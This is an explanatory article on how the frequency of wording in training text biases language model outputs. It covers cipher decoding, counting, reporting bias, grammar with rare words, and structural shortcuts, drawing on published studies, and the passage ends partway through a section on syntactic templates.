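# How Common Wording in Training Text Biases Language Model Outputs

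## Why does a model trained on text favour common wording?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use them to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of web pages, books and computer code, in which some phrases, questions and claims occur thousands of times more often than others. This imbalance can lead a model to give the stock answer to a famous riddle when the user has changed the riddle, to repeat a popular claim as if it were proven, or to build sentence after sentence on one syntactic template (a recurring sequence of parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun). The tendency to favour what is common in training text when the task gives no reason to do so is called frequency bias.

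### Learning to predict the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer passage.

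Training works on the same probabilities. The software takes a passage that somebody has already written, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. The quantity it tries to lower is the average negative log-probability, also known as the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

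Here N is the number of tokens and wᵢ is the i-th token. With base-2 logarithms, a token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 1 if the probability was one half, and about 10 if it was one in a thousand.

A corpus of four sentences is enough to show what this rewards:

- The banana is green.
- The banana is green.
- The banana is yellow.
- The banana is ripe.

In this example, each word is one token. After "the banana is", the word "green" appears twice, "yellow" once and "ripe" once. A model gets the lowest possible average loss at that position, 1.5 bits, by copying those proportions and giving the words probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. A model that gave "yellow" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each would better match the bananas in most kitchens, but its loss would be higher, at about 2.57 bits, because the formula measures only fit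 to the text.

Real models are neural networks, which apply what they have fitted in one context to similar contexts. This lets them answer questions nobody has asked before, whereas a table of counts would be useless for a new long passage, since most long passages occur only once. As in the banana example, though, training still pushes the model to assign probabilities that match how often each continuation appears in the text.

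### Pretraining and post-training

This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text in whatever style it receives. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers, human preferences between answers, or tasks that a program can check.

Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces errors copied from the training text, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It is less clear how much of the effect of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, survives. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjectured that pretraining shapes a model more than later instruction tuning, because it takes up much more of the training. However, they analysed only pretraining, and they wrote before developers began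 to use heavy post-training for step-by-step reasoning.

### How a sound prediction becomes a wrong answer

Favouring the common continuation is correct when the aim is to predict text, but it can give the wrong answer when someone asks a specific question.

Suppose that the training text contains 99 copies of a familiar question, which asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, for each copy of an altered version with two pounds of lead. Before processing the details of a prompt, a model fitted to this text has 99-to-1 odds in favour of the familiar version, which are its learned prior. A user then types the altered question, and the model treats the altered word as 20-to-1 evidence for the altered version. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a prior with evidence, the odds in favour of the familiar version fall to 99 / 20, or about 5 to 1. The familiar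 version still has a probability of 83%, so the model will probably answer that the two weigh the same.

The 20 to 1 weight given to the altered word is too low. The familiar question never mentions two pounds of lead, so the altered word should settle which question was asked, however strongly the prior favours the familiar version. If the word were weighted at 1,000 to 1, the altered version would be favoured by about 10 to 1, and at full weight the familiar version would be ruled out. Frequency therefore causes the mistake only when the evidence is also underweighted.

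McCoy and colleagues derive the same point for tasks with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a simple cipher. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In the cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(output) should not affect the answer. But a neural network rarely gives a wrong output a probability of exactly zero, so more common strings of words gain an advantage they should not have. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so internally.

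In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on a similar idea. In their account, a prompt brings up competing associations, each with a prior set by how often it occurred in pretraining, and the model follows the more frequent one. The proof makes the strong assumption that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can fail if the two cues have often appeared together in training, because the model may have learned which of them matters and can then avoid the error. They also give a weaker version that generalises the 99-and-20 example. In this version, the prompt may shift the odds by up to a fixed factor, and a large enough prior still prevails.

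Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. The researchers think this is because text often associates short distances with walking, and this association outweighs the need to bring the car.

### What counts as frequency bias

Favouring what is common in the training text is often correct. Someone who asks a vague question usually means what most people would mean by it, and the most common continuation of "the capital of France is" is also the true one. This preference is a bias only when the task gives no reason for it and it is systematic, meaning that it appears across many items, in the same direction, and again when someone repeats the test.

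This excludes many errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for one co-author's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The model didn't know the date and guessed at random. A repeatable error isn't necessarily a frequency bias either. When they asked the same model how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. They attribute this mainly to tokenization, because the model receives chunks of text rather than individual letters. A related reasoning model that spelled the word out got the right count. Stereotypes about social groups also come from training text, but they concern how a model portrays or treats people, and a separate literature covers them.

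Missing knowledge is the hardest of these to rule out, because a model tends to know less about things its training text seldom mentions. To test for it, Hu and colleagues paired scientists with very similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one decisive fact that excluded one of them. The model had to choose between the two names. Separately, they asked it about the decisive fact for each scientist. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a low thinking setting erred on 23.9%, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors. Much of the failure therefore came from not using knowledge that the model had.

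It is unclear whether frequency caused the failure, because Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training text of these models. Their results also went against the most obvious version of the hypothesis, since every model setting produced fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. They suggest that specific associations, such as one between a person and an award, mislead a model, rather than fame in general. That is plausible, but they have not counted the associations.

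Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, are more confident about fame. They model the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question as a popularity prior multiplied by a popularity-free belief. To test this, they kept questions and correct answers fixed and changed only the wrong options. Their most useful figures are the plain accuracies on one set of multi-step factual questions:

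| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |

The two larger models lose six or seven points when the wrong options are famous, which fits a learned prior, but the small model's score does not change. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous but irrelevant name can be easier to eliminate than an obscure one that fits the question. They also report that 99.8% of the errors in one test with popular wrong options went to an option more popular than the correct answer, but every wrong option in that test was more popular than the correct answer, so the figure is almost uninformative. They measure popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are at best a proxy for how often a name occurs in training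 text.

### Text is a skewed record of the world

A model's prior can also be wrong about the world, even when it is right about the text. People seldom write down what everybody knows, which contributes to reporting bias, a mismatch between how often something happens and how often people mention it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrated this bias with counts from roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

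Gordon and Van Durme explain this through the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore rarely mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. They also write about what interests them, so they write about murder more than breathing.

A model that only matched its text would reproduce the biases in that text, and early models did. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared three models' estimates of how often people do various things with published statistics. The models gave some probability to everyday actions that people rarely write about, but overall their estimates were less accurate than raw word counts, largely because they exaggerated rare events. One model greatly overestimated how often people die, perhaps because its training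 text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about people who have died.

Bananas are a real case as well as a toy one. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books, and Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that RoBERTa, a small model, ranked green first when they prompted it for the colour of most bananas. They then tested a range of models on objects with one typical colour. Counting colour words next to each object in books gives the right answer 44% of the time, and small models did no better. The largest version of GPT-3, with five examples in the prompt, reached 82%. As models grew, their answers moved towards human judgments while their match with the word counts levelled off or fell. (The books were not the models' actual training text, so the comparison is approximate.)

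Making a model larger does not always help. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine images and text. People who caption a picture write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog", and Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection really express a spatial relation. Models trained on such captions were poor at spatial relations, counting, negation and before-and-after judgments, and neither more data nor larger models fixed these weaknesses. Training on captions from annotators instructed to include such details did help.

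The two results are compatible. Colour words are common, and "black" means much the same for shoes and horses, so a model can use other sentences to infer a colour that people rarely state. By contrast, "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. A larger model can infer what people rarely state when the rest of the text supplies the necessary information, but it has little to work with when that information is missing too.

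### Errors that remain when training goes well

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would make some errors even if its training text were perfectly accurate. They compare generating text with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if statements count as valid when the model gives them more than a certain probability. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of missorting statements, minus correction terms that are small when the model fits its training text well and wrong statements far outnumber right ones.

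A model can't tell true statements from false ones when they follow no pattern, and birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once estimates how much the text leaves out, which is called the missing mass. A model whose probabilities match the text must give some probability to those unseen facts, and with 365 possible dates, nearly all of it goes to wrong ones. *Innovation* (2026) restates this result and adds further lower bounds. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear often in the text.

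The argument applies to base models. A system that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never err, and post-training can make a model behave more like this. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute the errors that remain after post-training partly to the tests developers use. Most of these tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score. Their bound concerns how often a model errs on facts with little support in the training text. It does not predict which wrong answer the model will give, or whether that answer will be the more familiar one.

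## Are models less accurate when the words or the answer are rare?

If models lean towards common text, they should err more often when the right answer is an unusual string of words, and their wrong answers should look more ordinary than the right ones. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Both are long out of date, so the scores below don't describe current models.

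### Predicting errors from the training task

Researchers often give language models tests designed for people, such as school exams. McCoy and colleagues argue that these tests can miss weaknesses that models have but people don't. They instead asked what habits a model's training task would produce. Biologists reason about animals in the same way. Clark's nutcracker has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, as one would expect, because it hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, while the scrub jay depends less on stored seeds.

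A system trained to predict internet text should, on this reasoning, be sensitive to three things:

- **Task frequency:** how often the training text illustrates the task. A model has had more practice at common tasks.
- **Output probability:** how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question.
- **Input probability:** how likely the text in the question is. McCoy and colleagues expected this to matter less than the other two.

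To test these predictions, they mostly chose tasks that a short, fixed procedure solves, where probability should make no difference. They claimed only that models are less accurate on rare cases than on common ones, not that models can't solve the rare ones. Accuracy can differ only if models make some errors, so they chose unusual tasks such as ciphers. Any style of prompt would work if rare and common cases got the same one, so they mostly used the quickest, asking for the answer directly without intermediate steps.

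### Decoding a shift cipher

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, S becomes F and T becomes G, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The reader decodes it by moving every letter back 13 places, whatever the message says.

McCoy and colleagues prepared messages at three levels of probability. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the result into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" All three are gibberish once encoded, and the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to check that the encoded versions were about equally improbable. The sets therefore differed mainly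 in how probable the answers were.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. The gap appeared in other tasks too:

| Task | GPT-4, probable answer | GPT-4, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
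| Joining the first letters of a list of words | 76% | 67% |

Pig Latin is a children's code in which "frog" becomes "ogfray". The article-swapping task has the largest gap in the table, but that gap is also the hardest to attribute to the answer alone, because the question and the answer share most of their text. Further experiments suggested that the answer was the main cause.

We can conclude that a model is drawn to common text only if its wrong answers are more common than the right ones, which a drop in accuracy alone does not show. McCoy and colleagues also tested this, by changing one word in each ordinary sentence to a similarly spelled word that made little sense there. One message ended in "a bridge of their owl", which GPT-4 decoded as "a bridge of their own". It also turned "otters" into "others" and "chanted" into "changed". Both models gave the ordinary sentence more often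 than the correct one. The same tendency can usefully correct spelling mistakes, but here it overrode letters in the input.

When GPT-4 could barely decode the text, its answers drifted further towards famous passages. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The model got almost no evidence from the letters, so its output depended almost entirely on the learned prior.

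Some errors don't fit this account, because the immediate context can lead a model to a wrong word that is rarer than the right one. In one message, GPT-4 decoded "This decision" as "This decryption", although "decision" is much more common. The prompt contained words about ciphers and decoding, and these influenced the answer.

Models are also biased towards common answers when counting. Given 29 letters to count, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that people write far more often. Larger numbers are generally both rarer and harder to count to, so McCoy and colleagues separated the effect of frequency from that of size. They picked numbers at least twice as frequent in web text as a close neighbour and compared them with the numbers one and two places on either side. The numbers in the two groups had the same average, but the models were much more accurate on the frequent ones.

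*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in all but two cases. Gemini scored zero on the cipher at every level of probability, and Claude 3 formed rare and common acronyms about equally well.

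### Rare versions of common tasks

Decoding any of the 25 possible shift ciphers takes the same skill, but people use some shifts far more than others. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest to explain, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift applied and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others.

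Frequency predicts only part of the ranking. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, though its accuracy still peaked at 13.

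McCoy and colleagues found an equally sharp contrast in arithmetic. They tested GPT-4 on the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, and on a similar formula with no everyday use, which is to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. For an input of 328, the correct answers are 622.4 and 490.2. GPT-4 got 33% of the Celsius conversions right and none of the other calculations. Because the same inputs give different answers under the two formulas, the researchers repeated the test with inputs chosen to make the answers the same. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the conversions and 0% on the other formula.

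It is less clear whether GPT-4 had learned the familiar formula but applied it only when the setting was recognisable, or had memorised pairs of temperatures. McCoy and colleagues tried to reduce the role of memory by using only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of web text. Accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. However, part of this gain had nothing to do with temperature, because accuracy also rose, by less, when they added a sentence that only told the model to return an answer based on an input.

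### Why the answer matters more than the question

The probability of the input had much weaker effects than the probability of the answer. When GPT-4 encoded sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it got 21% of ordinary sentences right and 11% of shuffled ones. In the reversal, Pig Latin and acronym tasks, the probability of the input made no significant difference. In counting, the effects were small, and more probable inputs sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

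McCoy and colleagues had expected this. A rare input is a problem only if the model needs that particular input in its training data, and neural networks can often handle new inputs that resemble old ones. But whenever the model is uncertain, its learned prior favours a more common answer over the correct rare one.

The shift of 13 can test this asymmetry because encoding and decoding are the same operation. In a 26-letter alphabet, moving a letter forward 13 places gives the same result as moving it back 13. Encoding turns normal English into gibberish, while decoding does the reverse, so if the output matters more than the input, decoding should be easier. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% on decoding and 21% on encoding. Reversing a list is also its own inverse, and there the scores were 97% when the result was a normal sentence and 86% when the model started from one.

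Models are much less accurate on rare inputs when the answer depends on a stored fact. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often in web text and 23% of those mentioned least often. These errors come from missing knowledge, not a preference for common wording.

Arithmetic lies somewhere in between. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models answered arithmetic questions much more accurately when the numbers were common in pretraining text. A model that had fully learned to add should do no better on common numbers. McCoy and colleagues suspect that when accuracy depends on how common the input is, the model has partly memorised individual cases instead of learning a rule, just as it may have memorised the encoded forms of particular words. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes the sums easier, so a fair comparison needs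 sums of similar difficulty.

### Models that reason before answering

All these results came from models that answered immediately. When McCoy and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work through the cipher step by step, it decoded more messages but still did better on common shifts and ordinary sentences. The o1 model, released in preview in September 2024, was a stronger test because OpenAI had trained it to reason step by step before answering.

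McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran o1 on part of their test suite. The model's accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is slightly wider than GPT-4's.

Task frequency mattered much less. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from first letters 76% of the time and from second letters only 3% of the time, whereas o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Differences can be hard to see when scores are this close to the maximum, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the ciphers had less probable answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

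OpenAI hid o1's chain of reasoning from users but reported its length. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost identical on both. Extra steps can thus compensate for unfamiliarity, though they require more computation. However, three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks showed almost no difference in length.

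McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference could enter a reasoning model either while it writes out the steps or when it settles on one line of reasoning because the result looks plausible. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of a third possibility, a slip after the steps are complete. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's training, had to decode the nonsense string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. Its reasoning was correct, and the answer should have been "rakibo zlmqwe", but it wrote "ranker zlmqwe", copying the second string exactly and replacing the first with an English word.

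Later tests cover reasoning models with different tasks. In *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of several kinds of cipher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an overall score of 57.7, against 17.8 for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. Models generally did better on text with a recognisable structure. *CipherBank* attributes this to models relying on expectations about language instead of applying the decoding rule. This is plausible, but structured text may be easier to decode for other reasons. On simpler tasks, there are now few errors left to study. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set high. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting.

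Models still miscount long rows of symbols, and their wrong answers tend to be round numbers. In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than a hundred model variants to count increasingly long rows of the same symbol. The models counted accurately up to some limit, then abruptly became inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far away, and 500 was the most common wrong answer across all the models. Variants with reasoning used several times as many tokens but were little more accurate, and sometimes did worse.

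This looks like GPT-4's "30" on a larger scale. A model seems to answer from its count while it has a usable one, and to give a number that people often write once it loses the count. Dai and Fan found a signal inside one open model, Gemma 3 27B, that rose in step with the true count and broke down where the answers went wrong. But they did not compare the guesses with how often each number occurs in text, and a person who had lost count would probably offer a round number too.

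### Grammar with rare words

Grammar is closer to what a language model learns in pretraining than ciphers or long rows of letters are. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether models still recognise correct grammar when the words are rare. It built on BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". BLiMP covers 67 constructions but mostly uses common words.

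White and Arase kept the constructions but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with words from three frequency bands. Words in the common band occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of English, while those in the rarest band occur between once in 6 million words and once in 60 million. Each band has 1,000 sentence pairs for every construction. In a pair with rare words, one sentence has jockeys antagonising "this reformist" and the other has them antagonising "these reformist".

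They obtained a judgement from each model in three ways. The first compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second does the same, but precedes each sentence with a line stating that the following sentence is grammatically acceptable. The third asks the model whether a sentence is acceptable and compares the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No".

Rare words made the sentences much less probable for all seven base models, but accuracy barely moved. On the first measure it fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points from the common band to the rarest, and larger models did not consistently hold up better. The two findings fit together because the test depends on the difference between two log-probabilities:

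margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

If an unfamiliar noun makes both sentences a thousand times less probable, it subtracts the same amount from both terms, so the margin stays the same. On average, the margin fell only from 2.70 to 2.62.

The small average change hides large ones in both directions. These are the average scores of six base models on the Yes/No question:

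| Construction | What decides the answer | Common words | Rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, first of two sets | Whether the verb can take an object | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Leaving out the object | Whether the verb allows it | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Causing an action ("closed the box") | Whether the verb can be used this way | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| "Himself", "herself" or "itself" | The gender of the noun | 97.9% | 89.4% |
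| "This" or "these" with a noun | Singular or plural endings | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Subject and verb | Singular or plural endings | 92.0% | 94.4% |

The scores fell where the answer depends on a fact about one particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, but telling them apart requires knowing that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. Subject-verb agreement doesn't require this kind of knowledge, because the endings show which words are singular and which are plural. For this reason, White and Arase don't conclude that models lose their grammar when words become rare. The models still apply the general rule but have less information about the individual verb or noun. By the definition in the previous section, most of this decline is missing knowledge, not frequency bias.

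Frequency bias is a better explanation for the scores that rose. One common-word item begins "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants" and continues with either "has" or "have". The subject is the lieutenant, so "has" is right, but "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence, which biases the model towards the wrong verb. The bias is weaker when the nearby noun is a rare word like "zombis". Accuracy on the Yes/No question for items with this structure rose from 82.3% with common words to 87.3% with the rarest, so common wording can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

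The size of the drop also depends on how the model is tested. When the task was to judge a missing object, base models lost 14 points on the Yes/No question but less than 2 when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities. However, they started at only 67% on the second measure, so their scores had less room to fall. The two measures differed most for the version of Gemma 4 31B post-trained as an assistant, which averaged 58.9% on sentence probabilities and 88.3% on the Yes/No question. Post-training changes which sentences a model is likely to write, so its raw probabilities are a poor guide to its judgement of grammar.

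### Are rare items simply harder?

A rare item may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to training text. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80% when sorting words in alphabetical order to 32% when sorting them in reverse. McCoy and colleagues estimate that web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but most people would also find reverse order harder, so either frequency or difficulty could explain the drop.

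McCoy and colleagues used number sorting as a comparison. Web text mentions descending order only about one and a half times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 80% and 82%. Reversing an order is therefore not hard in itself, although reversing the alphabet may still be. The ciphers are more convincing, because nothing about the task makes a shift of 2 harder than shifts of 1, 3 and 13. The errors on "owl" and "otters" are stronger evidence still. Difficulty alone would predict more mistakes of every kind, but these mistakes produced the more ordinary word that McCoy and colleagues had named in advance. They suspect that people would make some of the same substitutions, but they did not test people.

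White and Arase did compare models with people. Three native English speakers judged 720 sentence pairs from 12 constructions. In the eight constructions that White and Arase had chosen because models did worse with rare words, people did worse too:

| | Common words | Rarest words |
|---|---|---|
| People could not decide | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| People chose correctly, when they decided | 97.7% | 87.7% |
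| Models were correct on the same pairs | 90.0% | 83.3% |

For the rarest words, people gave an unknown word as the reason for more than half of their "cannot decide" answers. People also stayed about 98% accurate on the three constructions chosen because models had stayed accurate on them. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. Some of the original decline therefore came from pairs that people also found unclear. The remaining 4.2 points are only a rough estimate, because the common and rare bands contained different sentences rather than the same sentences with one word changed.

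Two other explanations fit the results less well. One is that rare words break into more tokens, which lengthened the average sentence from 9.7 tokens in the common band to 14.0 in the rarest. But when White and Arase compared only pairs of similar token length, the average decline on sentence probabilities grew from 1.5 points to 2.4. The other is that rare words seldom appear together. In the rarest band, 86% of the linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18% in the common band. But within each construction and band, the quarter of items with the most familiar combinations scored only 2.2 points higher than the quarter with the least familiar, far too little to explain the 15-point fall in passives.

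## Can sentence structure alone determine the answer?

White and Arase found that models can apply grammatical rules to words that rarely appear in their training text. Models must therefore recognise sentence structure partly independently of the words. This ability could also cause errors. If nearly all the questions about countries in the training text had the same structure, a model might answer any question with that structure by naming a country, even when the correct answer was something else. It would then be relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but doesn't make the answer correct.

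### Structural shortcuts in older models

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found structural shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by interpreting the passive correctly, or by answering yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. That shortcut wrongly gives yes if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

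They looked for three such shortcuts and counted how often each gave the right answer in MNLI, a common training set of 392,702 sentence pairs:

| Say yes if the second sentence is... | Example where this fails | Right in MNLI | Wrong in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
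| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the cases in the rows below it. About half of the 261 exceptions involve a negation, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about "not" and keep the shortcut for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues then generated a test set, HANS, in which the shortcuts fail on half the examples. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best models at the time. All four nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. On pairs where it didn't, most scores were below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects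 from objects, so it probably had the information it needed and didn't use it.

People found the test fairly hard too. Crowdworkers scored 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

To find out whether the training data was responsible, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS. This added only about 8% to the data, but the models then did very well on HANS, though one that ignores word order still failed where order mattered. The models might have memorised the new patterns, so the researchers also tested them on constructions left out of the extra data. BERT handled some of these well but seems to have picked up a new shortcut on others. When the extra data included passives only in pairs where the second sentence did not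 follow from the first, BERT got every passive pair wrong where the second sentence did follow.

Making models larger did not solve the problem by itself. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model thousands of times larger than BERT scored 51.6% on HANS, close to chance. It reached 73.2% when the prompt included worked examples.

### Turning a question into a template

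The shortcuts in HANS depend on which words two sentences share. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also rely on the order of the parts of speech. A tagger, a program that labels each word's part of speech, turns "Where is Paris located?" into adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. This sequence is the question's syntactic template. Other words can fill the same template, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Models also reuse frequent templates in their own prose, but this section covers whether a template in the prompt can change the answer.

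Whether two sentences share a template depends on how detailed the tags are. Shaib and colleagues used a set of 57 tags in their experiments, with separate tags for question adverbs like "where" and ordinary adverbs like "quickly". The two Paris sentences therefore match only under broader tags.

A template can become a cue to a subject area, or domain, if it is much more common there than elsewhere:

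P(template | domain) ≫ P(template)

Suppose there are 17 equally common domains, and each has one template that no other domain uses. Each template then has a probability of 1 within its own domain but 1/17, or about 6%, across the whole dataset. A correlation like this is often harmless because style does give clues about topic. It causes errors when a model follows the template even though the words indicate a different domain. For example, if someone asks about food in Paris using the same sentence structure as the location question, the model may answer "France" when it should name a food such as croissants.

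### Giving each kind of fact its own template

Real training text contains so many sentence structures that it is hard to isolate the effect of one, so Shaib and colleagues created their own correlation between structure and domain. They took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from T-REx, a dataset derived from Wikipedia. They treated each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, as a domain and gave it a single template. They kept the wording vague because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal that the answer is a place.

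Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which here had 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects and 17 kinds of fact. They then tested five versions of each prompt. The table shows the versions of the Paris question they use as an illustration, and the experiment's country template with Paris filled in. In the experiment, the model had to supply the next word, "France".

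| Version | Illustration | Prompt in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: wording from training | Where is Paris located? | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonym: similar words, same template | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonym: opposite words, same template | Where is Paris undefined? | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
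| Disfluent: random words, same template | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| Paraphrase: same meaning, new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and |

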